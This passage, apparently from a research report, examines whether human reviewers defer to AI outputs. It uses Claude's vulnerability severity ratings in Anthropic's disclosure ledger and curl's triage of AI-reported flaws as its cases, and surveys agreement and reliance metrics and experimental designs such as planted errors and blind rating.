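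In both cases, Claude could find the faulty code in the source but could learn much less from it about who holds the necessary credentials or how customers set up their servers. Anthropic similarly says that maintainers often have severity rules for their own project that Claude can't access when it assigns a rating. It says the firms tend to rate lower than Claude because they take this context into account. If that is right, giving Claude a description of typical installations might fix many of the inflated ratings.

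### Why a reproduced flaw is better evidence than an agreed grade

Trying to reproduce a flaw can show that the AI was wrong, however much the reviewer trusts it. Many of Claude's findings are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports the error when this happens. If the flaw isn't real, a reviewer who follows the steps in Claude's report will normally see no error. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced 112 findings of this kind in the Firefox browser, and that all of them were real.

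A severity rating has no comparable test. Nothing visibly fails if "critical" should have been "medium", so there is much more room for anchoring.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the company's public entry for the Temporal flaw, shows that Claude found the flaw by analysing the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. No outside firm had rated it. Temporal fixed the flaw, so it was real, but its "critical" rating had not gone through the review that is supposed to catch inflated ratings.

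Even after reproducing a reported behaviour, a reviewer may not know whether it is a vulnerability. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, received a Mythos Preview report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes that curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Running the code would not necessarily have shown that those three were false positives, because the reviewer also has to know how the program is meant to behave.

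A larger batch arrived in November 2026 from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with material for reproducing each one. Claude had rated one medium and 44 low.

| The curl maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
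| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last finding had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported. But 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems. A reviewer who only tried to reproduce the problems would probably have approved nearly all 41, while the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities.

The count of five would probably have been higher under curl's earlier rules. Stenberg explains that the project had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more unlikely problems as plain bugs. Even so, these maintainers could see the AI's ratings and rejected most of its claims, so seeing a rating doesn't always lead to deference.

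### Whether the maintainers' ratings expose deference by the firms

The firms matched Claude on 88% of findings, while the final ratings in Echo's comparison matched on 13 of 27, or 48%. One possible explanation is that the firms are deferring to Claude while the maintainers are judging for themselves.

The samples' different mixes of ratings explain little of the gap. Claude rated eight of Echo's 27 findings critical, a much larger share than in the dashboard's table, and critical is the rating the firms dispute most. But if the final raters had agreed with Claude's ratings at each severity level as often as the firms did, they would still have matched about 22 of the 27.

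Most of the gap disappears when Echo's findings are counted the same way as the May figures, by how many of Claude's high and critical ratings stayed in those two bands. Claude rated 23 of Echo's findings high or critical, and 16 of them stayed there. The final list has 17 in those bands because it also includes a flaw in jq, a data-processing tool, that moved up from medium.

| Who rated the findings after Claude | Valid findings Claude rated high or critical | Share that stayed high or critical |
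|---|---|---|
| Nearly all by security firms, to May 2026 | 1,587 | 69% |
| Security firms, ledger findings, to November 2026 | 1,430 | 96% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers, Echo's comparison | 23 | 70% |

On this measure, the firms in May were as strict as the final raters, except on the ledger findings, from which most of the firms' downgrades seem to be missing. The final raters do look stricter about using the word "critical". If each critical rating had the same 56% chance of surviving as in the dashboard's table, the chance that at most one of eight would survive is less than 2%. With so few cases, that is only a reason to investigate further.

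The 27 findings weren't a random sample either. They were among the first that Anthropic made public, and it publishes findings once a flaw has a fix or the disclosure period has run out. Flaws that maintainers fix quickly may differ in severity from the rest. Echo cautions that the findings sent to the firms were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security. Echo has a commercial interest in showing that AI findings need more work before customers can act on them, but the public records for Temporal and MinIO match the final ratings it reports.

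Maintainers know the software better than an outside firm, and they don't work for Anthropic. But they may have reasons to prefer a low rating, since a severe one can embarrass the project and create urgent work for its volunteers. Stenberg has heard of users whose contracts require them to address vulnerability alerts within a set number of days, so a published flaw can cause trouble for many people who were never at risk. He says curl's maintainers have given up on CVSS and grade flaws from their own knowledge of the code and how people use it. That knowledge is a good reason to trust their ratings, but outsiders can't easily check how they arrived at them.

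It isn't always clear whether the maintainer rated a flaw without seeing the AI's rating. Temporal published its score on 1 April 2026, more than five weeks before Anthropic sent it the report, according to Anthropic's ledger. That would make the score fully independent. However, Temporal reserved the CVE number on 30 March, a day after Anthropic logged the finding, and credited an outside discovery, so Anthropic may have told Temporal about the flaw informally. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck cites this case as one of several in which the fix seems to predate the report, and suggests in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that some maintainers may have found and fixed the flaws on their own.

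People also disagree about severity when no AI is involved. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Mattermost, Inc* (2026), Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, and US government analysts matched on 78.8% of the scoring choices for flaws in Mattermost's software. In *CVE-2026-46406*, the software company Red Hat scores a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool at 6.8, above the government's 6.1, because the exposed text might contain passwords and other secrets. So a maintainer's disagreement with a firm's rating doesn't show that the firm deferred to Claude. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, but that doesn't show the maintainer is right.

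These figures show that the firms don't simply approve what they receive, but they may still be anchored by Claude's ratings. The firm rated the MinIO flaw "high", between Claude's "critical" and the maintainer's "medium". Anchoring would produce such a rating, but "high" is also a reasonable view of a flaw that scored 6.9.

### What a researcher could compute from the ledger

Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. For findings that have reached the maintainer, it shows Claude's rating and, where they exist, the firm's and the maintainer's. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each report, a code that changes if anyone alters the text. Once a report is public, readers can use the hash to check that nobody has edited its ratings since the hash was published. According to Anthropic, if a firm later revises its rating, the public entry shows both the old and new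 ratings.

A researcher could compare each pair of raters using only the findings that all three rated. Every comparison would then cover the same flaws, so differences between samples could no longer explain why firms agree with Claude more often than maintainers do. With enough findings, the researcher could also check whether the pattern changes over time or differs between types of flaw.

The ledger could also provide a rough test for anchoring. If the firms anchored on Claude's ratings, then among findings that maintainers rated medium, the firms should have given higher ratings to those Claude rated critical than to those it rated high. But the same pattern would appear if Claude and the firms had both noticed dangers that the maintainers missed. The direct reports offer another comparison, because those maintainers rated Claude's findings without a firm's opinion in between, although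 Anthropic didn't choose at random which reports to send directly.

Garrity notes that the data have a serious gap because the ledger omits the individual CVSS choices behind the ratings, and the three raters may not have used the same method. If Claude rated the worst case and the maintainer rated a typical installation, they could give different ratings even if they agreed on every fact. A researcher could recover some of the maintainers' choices from public records such as the one for Temporal. This would also fill in missing ratings. For example, Anthropic's entry for the Temporal flaw had no maintainer rating, even though Temporal had published one.

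Some findings would still be missing. The ledger lists only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it can't be used to measure how often firms reject a finding altogether. Anthropic also withdrew the MinIO report in August 2026 without giving a reason, and its page, *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), no longer displays the three ratings. In the November update, Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Anyone working from an older copy would need to remove them to avoid counting the same flaw twice.

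The ledger doesn't record whether the firms saw Claude's rating before choosing their own. Anthropic could easily say whether they did, and it could measure how much the rating influences the firms by hiding it for a random share of the findings.

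## Measures that separate judgement from acceptance

The security firms in Anthropic's programme gave the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of the findings in the November table. That figure can't show how much of the agreement was deference, because it measures only whether the two ratings match. Researchers who study how people take advice have better measures, but each needs more data than an approval log holds and can mislead in a different way.

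### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the proportion of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high by chance when most items belong to one category. Suppose an analyst and an AI each label 3 of the same 100 alerts malicious, with no overlap. Their raw agreement is 94%, even though they disagree about every alert that either one labelled malicious.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

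kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. The analyst and the AI each label 97% of alerts harmless, so their chance agreement is (0.97 × 0.97) + (0.03 × 0.03), or 94.2%. Their kappa is about −0.03, so they agree no more often than chance would predict. For Claude and the security firms, observed agreement is 88.0% and chance agreement is 45.8%, which gives a kappa of 0.78. This is good agreement by the usual rules of thumb.

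Reading either number as evidence of quality assumes that the raters worked independently. If two specialists separately rate a flaw critical, something about the flaw probably led them both to that rating. If the second specialist saw the first one's rating, the match is weaker evidence. Kappa adjusts for coincidence but not for copying, so a reviewer who copied all of Claude's ratings would get a perfect kappa of 1.

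Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a visible suggestion can inflate agreement. They had 410 online workers label quotations from community conversations by theme. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 or by Meta's Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each quotation, and the majority decided its final labels. The researchers scored GPT-4 against these final labels with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

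Suggestions also made the workers agree with each other more. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers applied rose from 8% to 38%. So if a toolmaker reports that three specialists reviewed the same draft and agreed with one another, their agreement may still reflect deference to the draft rather than sound judgement.

Some of the increase may have been a real improvement, since a suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 quotations to 19. The unaided workers may have missed most of these quotations, or the workers who saw suggestions may have adopted the model's broader reading of the theme. Even high agreement would not distinguish between these explanations.

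Specialists showed a similar shift in a much smaller study. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label paragraphs of interview transcripts, with and without suggestions from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. On average, experts working alone applied 44% of the labels the model had chosen, while those who saw its choices applied 71%.

Hiding the answers may not be enough to make raters independent. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with the unaided workers, though neither model saw the other's labels. The workers' inconsistency may explain part of the gap, but two models can also have similar biases and therefore make the same mistakes.

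### Acceptance of correct and wrong advice

With ground truth for each item, the acceptance rate can be split in two:

acceptance of correct advice = sound items accepted ÷ sound items shown

acceptance of wrong advice = flawed items accepted ÷ flawed items shown

Reviewer A, who approved all 100 threats, accepted 100% of the AI's correct entries and 100% of its wrong ones. Reviewer B accepted 90% of the correct entries and 10% of the wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who can't tell right advice from wrong should accept both at the same rate, so the gap between the two rates is the evidence of judgement.

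Their hypothetical example shows why accuracy is no substitute. An AI is right 70% of the time, and people accept half of its advice at random. Two different explanations of the advice then each raise accuracy by ten points. The two acceptance rates follow from their figures:

| | All advice accepted | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
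| First explanation | 30% | 43% | 0% | 60% |
| Second explanation | 90% | 86% | 100% | 60% |

With the second explanation, people accept every error the AI makes and reject only a few items, all of them correct. They are more accurate than before only because they accept more advice from an AI that is usually right.

Something milder seems to have happened in the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations apparently made people follow the AI a little more whether it was right or wrong, which raised appropriate reliance overall because the AI was right three times in four.

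The rate for wrong advice is hard to estimate when the tool is good. If one draft in 50 is flawed, a team has to establish the truth about 500 drafts to find about ten flawed ones. The rate also depends on the kind of flaw. The online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures caught obvious errors far more often than subtle ones, so an average over one mix of errors is a poor guide to the rate for a different mix.

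### First answers and revised answers

Neither acceptance rate shows whether a reviewer already agreed with the AI. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares people's answers before and after the advice, counting only cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

The simplest measure of this kind, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses, is the switch fraction:

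switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's

It indicates how often people change their minds, but not whether they should have. Schemmer and colleagues split it by who was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ correct first answers that met wrong advice

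In the phishing experiment, for instance, when participants had a wrong answer and received correct advice, they switched to the advice 14 times and kept their own answer 8 times, so their relative AI reliance was 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. Relative self-reliance also avoids the problem with the pathologists' 7% automation bias rate, because it counts only cases in which an automation bias error was possible.

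Either measure can mislead on its own. A reviewer who never changes an answer scores 100% on relative self-reliance, and one who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily one measure alone can mislead. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a text classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

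| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with the influential words highlighted | 38.9% | 69.5% |

Without highlighting, participants whose first answer was correct kept it 71.9% of the time after wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants whose first answer was wrong also kept it about 70% of the time after correct advice, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to spot errors. With highlighted words, participants switched 39% of the time after correct advice and 31% after wrong advice, up from 30% and 28%. They may therefore have distinguished somewhat between correct and wrong advice, though the statistical evidence for the change is borderline.

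An intervention can also improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features, meaning people corrected more of their own mistakes. But examples also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, meaning people adopted more of the AI's mistakes. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a clear success.

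Both measures leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. If a reviewer thinks the bogus GitHub threat is real and the AI then confirms it, the error appears in neither number, although the confirmation may have stopped the reviewer from looking it up. Asking for a first answer may also change what people do. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may become attached to their first guess, and that many real decisions don't include one. According to Raees and Papangelis, little research has examined whether such measures are valid across domains.

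### Weight of advice for scores and estimates

Numerical answers, such as severity scores, can move part of the way towards the AI's. The usual measure for this is the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues credit to Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Family doctors in one cancer-risk study cited by Rosbach and colleagues gave an AI's estimates an average weight of about 0.54. Suppose a reviewer scores a vulnerability at 5.0 and then sees the AI's score of 9.0:

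| Final score | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10.0 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows, the values fall outside the range 0 to 1 because the reviewer moved away from the advice or went past it. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which can hide the size of the effect. The normalised version divides the distance the reviewer moved by that distance plus the distance left to the AI's answer. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it gives the same value for a reviewer who moved towards the AI's answer, to 6.0, and one who moved away from it, to 3.0.

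The original formula is undefined when the reviewer's first answer equals the AI's, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, a reviewer who starts at 6.9, sees the AI's 7.0 and settles on 7.4 has a weight of 5. The larger limitation is that this measure and the switch fraction both describe reliance without showing whether it was appropriate, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. To determine that, researchers still need to know the right score, as they did in the pathology experiment.

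### Signal detection applied to the student pilot

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of item and how readily they say yes. It starts from a hit rate, here the share of realistic threats that a student accepted, and a false-alarm rate, the share of bogus threats that the student accepted. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The value of z is 0 for a share of 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones.

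sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A sensitivity of 0 means the person can't tell realistic threats from bogus ones. A response bias of 0 means they don't lean either way, and a negative bias means they lean towards saying yes.

Mbaka and Tuma's pilot has the necessary data because each student judged ten realistic and ten bogus threats. Students with ChatGPT-3.5 and no diagram accepted an average of 9.4 realistic threats and 4.7 bogus ones, so their rates were 0.94 and 0.47:

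sensitivity = z(0.94) − z(0.47) = 1.55 − (−0.08) = 1.63

response bias = −½ × [1.55 + (−0.08)] = −0.74

The same calculation for all four groups gives these approximate values:

| Help given | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.31 | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| Diagram | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.63 | −0.74 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and diagram | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −0.76 |

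Both groups with ChatGPT said yes much more readily than the groups without it, and by almost the same amount. Their discrimination rose in the group without a diagram but fell sharply in the group with one. The two groups' acceptance rates were fairly close, so a study that recorded only acceptance would have missed most of the difference.

The calculation also helps explain why students with ChatGPT alone got hardly more verdicts right than students without help. With a sensitivity of 1.63 and no tendency to say yes, they would have got about 15.9 right instead of 14.7, so their readiness to accept threats cancelled most of the benefit.

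These values are rough because they come from the averages of small student groups. Even if all the judgements were independent, the rise from 1.14 to 1.63 would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could well be chance. The fall to 0.23 and the shift towards yes are larger, but judgements by the same student aren't independent, so those results are also less certain than they look. Small changes in the number of threats accepted also matter near the top of the scale. If the students with ChatGPT alone had accepted 9.0 realistic threats instead of 9.4, their sensitivity would have been 1.36 instead of 1.63.

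A group in which half the students accept everything and half judge carefully may also have the same average as a group of uniformly mediocre judges. Scoring each student separately would reveal the difference. However, a student who accepts all ten realistic threats has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust such rates slightly.

The numbers measure the students and ChatGPT together. If the students copied every verdict, the 1.63 would be ChatGPT's sensitivity. Reviewing an AI-written list is different because the AI has in effect said yes to every item, so a reviewer who copies it accepts sound and flawed items alike and shows no sensitivity. Reviewer B's sensitivity is 2.56 regardless of how many flawed threats the list contains.

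A tendency to answer yes can be sensible where missed attacks do serious harm. Signal detection analysis measures this tendency separately from the ability to discriminate, but it can't show whether the tendency is justified.

### Losses from misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

To judge the policy as well, a researcher needs to put a value on each outcome. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the reviewer's actual score with the score an ideal reviewer could have achieved from the same evidence. Its measure applies to cases where the reviewer's own answer differs from the AI's.

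Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree about 100 alerts. Sixty involve unfamiliar malware, and the AI is right about 48 of them. The other 40 involve the company's own backups, and the AI is right about 8. Each correct verdict earns one point. The analyst follows the AI on 50 of the malware alerts and 30 of the backup alerts. Within each type, the AI is right equally often whether or not the analyst follows it.

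| Reviewer | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follows the AI, which beats always following the analyst | 56 |
| Benchmark: follows the AI on malware and the analyst on backups | 80 |
| Ideal reviewer who must follow the AI 80 times, as the analyst did | 68 |
| The actual analyst | 56 |

The third reviewer follows the AI on all 60 malware alerts and on only 20 backup alerts. With that score, the analyst's shortfall splits into two parts:

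reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal at the same reliance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (80 − 68) ÷ 24 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (ideal at the same reliance − actual) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (68 − 56) ÷ 24 = 0.5

Half of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often (reliance loss) and half from following it on the wrong alerts (discrimination loss). Telling analysts how accurate the AI is overall might reduce the reliance loss, but to reduce the discrimination loss they need help recognising which alerts the AI handles badly. An analyst who followed the AI exactly 60 times, the ideal number, but chose the alerts at random would have no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 1.2, so the rate alone would not reveal the complete lack of judgement.

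Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with law-school admission questions and suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

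In another, an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reviewer would have gained little by overruling it. Such an experiment is a poor test of whether people can correct an AI. The same could happen in a security study that pairs beginners with a strong model. Both losses are also divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline, so they would become unstable as that gap approached zero.

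The method requires many cases, each with the reviewer's own answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer. It also requires an agreed value for each outcome. In the researchers' illustration, 200 people make 20 decisions each. When every case is unique, as threat descriptions usually are, the data can't show how often the AI is right about cases of that type. A simple calculation then assumes the ideal reviewer already knows each correct answer, which sets the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues get a lower estimate by grouping similar cases.

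The framework is designed for a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a reviewer who settles on a severity score halfway between his own and the AI's. A discrimination loss also doesn't show whether the reviewer misjudged the AI or himself.

### What process logs add

All of these measures compare answers. Process evidence covers what reviewers did before answering, such as how long they took, what they opened or changed, and what reasons they wrote. Software can record most of this without ground truth, so people may be too quick to treat fast approvals or a lack of edits as signs of deference.

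A quick approval can still be well founded. Mbaka and Tuma give the example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a web form. A practitioner may correctly confirm that threat to an exposed web page from the description alone, but he has to go back to the diagrams and requirements for a threat specific to one product. An expert may also approve a draft alert assessment in seconds because he investigated the alert before the draft appeared.

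Slow work does not show that someone resisted the AI. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, yet their labels moved sharply towards the model's. In Choi and colleagues' study, experts sped up with AI suggestions, from 96 words a minute to 225, and their labels also moved towards the model's. Time is most informative when it is extremely short. Nobody can read a 2,000-word threat model in ten seconds, so a reviewer who approves one that quickly has not read it in full, though they may already know the system.

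Records of opened sources are more useful if they distinguish the underlying evidence from the AI's account of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI also followed its advice more often and made more use of its explanations. People who used the underlying evidence tended to be less willing to rely on the AI. For a security team, this suggests counting visits to the raw log or source code separately from clicks on "show reasoning". These findings are correlations, though, and sceptical people may just look at the evidence more. People may also open a page without reading it.

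The presence or absence of edits doesn't show whether a reviewer evaluated the draft. An absence of edits, like the Hamming loss of zero at JPMorgan, can reflect agreement or inattention. A reviewer can also rewrite three sentences for style without testing any claim in the draft, and some changes, like many in the university SOC, save the reviewer work.

Written reasons are better evidence of judgement if they contain something the AI's draft did not. "Plausible attack with serious impact" could be copied from the draft. "Branch protection is on for this repository, checked in settings" describes a check that could have led to rejection and that a colleague can verify. The requirement for written reasons has to apply to rejections as well as acceptances, which it did not in the pilot.

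Process logs are most useful when the analysis contains known errors. If a reviewer approves a flawed threat after reading the source code for ten minutes, he probably lacked the knowledge to catch the flaw, and telling him to slow down won't help. If he approves it in eight seconds without opening anything, and his own earlier answer shows he had that knowledge, deference is the more likely explanation.

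## Study designs that reveal whether reviewers are checking

Ordinary work seldom produces drafts with known errors, so a company has to set up a test to find out whether its reviewers are checking. Researchers have seven main designs for this. In most, the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter to a person who judges by the evidence, such as the AI's verdict on an otherwise identical item, and looks for a change in the reviewers' answers.

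| Design | What the researcher varies | If reviewers judge for themselves | If reviewers defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | Whether people see the AI's answer | They accept no more flawed items with the AI than without it | They accept more flawed items with the AI |
| Independent-first review | Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer | They switch mainly when the AI is right | They switch whether it is right or wrong |
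| Planted errors | Whether an item contains a known mistake | They accept sound items and reject flawed ones | They accept both |
| Altered label | The AI's verdict on the same item | Their answer stays the same | Their answer follows the label |
| Hidden author | Whether people know a machine wrote it | Their answer stays the same | They accept more when they know |
| Fresh answer | Whether the form is blank or pre-filled | Their answers are the same on both forms | The pre-filled form brings them closer to the AI |
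| Blind raters | Whether raters see earlier scores | They agree about equally either way | They agree much less when the scores are hidden |

Each design has blind spots, so the better studies combine several.

### Phishing analysts with and without an AI's verdict

The clearest experiment on professional security analysts combined planted errors, altered labels and a group without AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges whether reported emails are phishing, before the agent's general release. Each of the 167 analysts, all from outside Microsoft, judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and received the emails classified as malicious first. A third group received the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI was involved.

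The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For a planted miss, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and added an explanation from a similar but harmless email. Planted false alarms worked the other way round. Each analyst's queue contained one error of each kind. The table shows how often analysts gave the same verdict as the agent, or, in the group without AI, the verdict the agent would have shown them:

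| Verdict | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, planted error | 46% | 17% |

More than half of the analysts with the agent accepted a planted false alarm, but 48% of the unaided analysts made the same mistake because the emails were hard, so the acceptance rate is not good evidence of deference. Slightly fewer analysts with the agent (46%) accepted a planted miss, but only 17% of unaided analysts missed the same emails, so the agent probably caused most of those errors.

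A "not malicious" verdict from the agent raised analysts' agreement with that verdict by 21 percentage points when it was right and 29 when it was wrong. Their signal detection sensitivity on these emails was about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it. So, as deference would predict, the agent made them more willing to clear an email but no better at telling which ones were safe.

It still raised scores under the study's rules, which gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one. On the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, an average analyst would earn about 18.5 points with the agent and 15.7 without. The analysts also knew that 95% of these verdicts were right. Bono concludes that showing analysts such emails has little benefit, since they mostly agree with the agent. But the analysts caught about half of the planted misses, which would go undetected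 if no person saw the emails.

The order of the emails may explain part of the 29 points. Analysts with the agent always saw the planted miss late in the queue, among harmless emails, while those without AI saw the emails in random order. The third group, which saw the emails in the same order as the agent group but without verdicts, would be the better comparison, but the main results on planted errors don't include it.

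Comparing reviewers who use AI with a group who don't has other weaknesses. In a small company, one unusually good expert can make either group look better. In threat modelling, people working without the AI's analysis also write different threats from the AI's, so the groups can't be compared item by item unless both judge the same claims. Altering the AI's labels to see whether reviewers notice works only if the explanation fits the false label, and a reviewer who spots one bad fit may distrust every later label.

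### First answers, hidden authors and blank forms

Independent-first review suits small panels because each reviewer serves as their own comparison. Kim and colleagues, for instance, collected 360 readings from nine radiologists, more than they had calculated they needed.

People who assess the same cases twice, first alone and then with AI, may improve or change their minds just because they are taking a second look. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study in which 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with a language model's help. The paper acknowledges that both rounds took place on the same day and that every doctor worked without the model first. A doctor who corrected a diagnosis may have learned from the model or simply had more time to think. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between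 rounds so that participants would remember less, but a threat modeller is likely to remember a flaw in a familiar product for longer than that. It is safer to have participants analyse a different product in each round, with half of them starting with the AI.

Researchers testing the effect of authorship should show all reviewers the same text, telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a colleague did. Comparing real AI and human work is less informative, because the texts differ too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision on mammograms after a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Readers may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague, or the AI's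 mistakes may have been easier to spot. Overall accuracy was still lower after an AI opinion (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

A study that hides who wrote each draft also can't detect deference to confident writing in general. A reviewer who accepts any well-organised draft will treat the AI's and the colleague's alike and appear unbiased. Specialists may recognise an AI's style and so know which drafts it wrote.

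A fresh-answer test compares a form that already says "Severity: high" with one where the reviewer must enter the severity. It would have been useful at JPMorgan, where seven experts left every label unchanged. But different answers on the two forms don't always mean reviewers failed to check, since they may leave a default they find merely defensible. The test also fails if the AI's answer appears elsewhere on the screen, since reviewers can copy it.

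### Raters who cannot see each other's scores

Separate ratings show how far specialists agree before they discuss a draft or see the AI's score.

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, provides an example from infrastructure-as-code, the files that companies use to set up cloud servers and networks automatically. The benchmark gives language models 100 tasks, such as creating a private storage area. Three cloud-security engineers scored a sample of the tasks, not the code that the models wrote, without seeing one another's ratings. Shaw measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

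| What the engineers judged | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the task was realistic | 0.39 |
| Whether it contained made-up details | 0.27 |
| Whether its architecture was coherent | 0.21 |
| Whether it tested a meaningful security decision | 0.06 |

On the last question, the engineers agreed barely more than chance would predict. The sample was probably small, since the percentages elsewhere in the paper fit 18 tasks or a multiple of 18. Kappa can also be low when raters give nearly every item the same score. Still, these results are a reason to question panels that agree almost perfectly. If a company's experts reach a kappa of 0.2 when they rate drafts separately and 0.8 after seeing the AI's scores, most of their agreement in the second case comes from seeing those scores.

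Blind rating fails if raters can all see the AI's verdict, because they may all defer to it even when they can't see each other's ratings. Blind rating also doesn't show who is right when raters disagree. Shaw had no firm standard for judging a language model on architecture because the engineers' agreement on the same question was low.

### Ground truth from outside the review

Vulnerable training applications provide correct answers that don't depend on the reviewers. Adamov and colleagues tested ThreMoLIA, their GPT-5-based tool, on two of these applications. They also ran Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, an established program that works from a diagram and STRIDE, on the same two. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible.

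| Application | Known vulnerabilities | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 58 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 65 (93%) | 39 (56%) |

The total of 58 combines two ThreMoLIA configurations that had extra documentation. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46, still well ahead of Microsoft's tool. Ten of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's tool missed were in VulnBank's AI customer support. Without those ten, ThreMoLIA leads on VulnBank by 48 to 35 out of 53, so its advantage doesn't come only from finding vulnerabilities in AI features.

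Both applications are public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but the model could still recognise a distinctive design. The expert's matching is another weakness. A vague threat such as "weak input checks let an attacker misuse the service" could cover several vulnerabilities, and a lenient expert would count it as a match.

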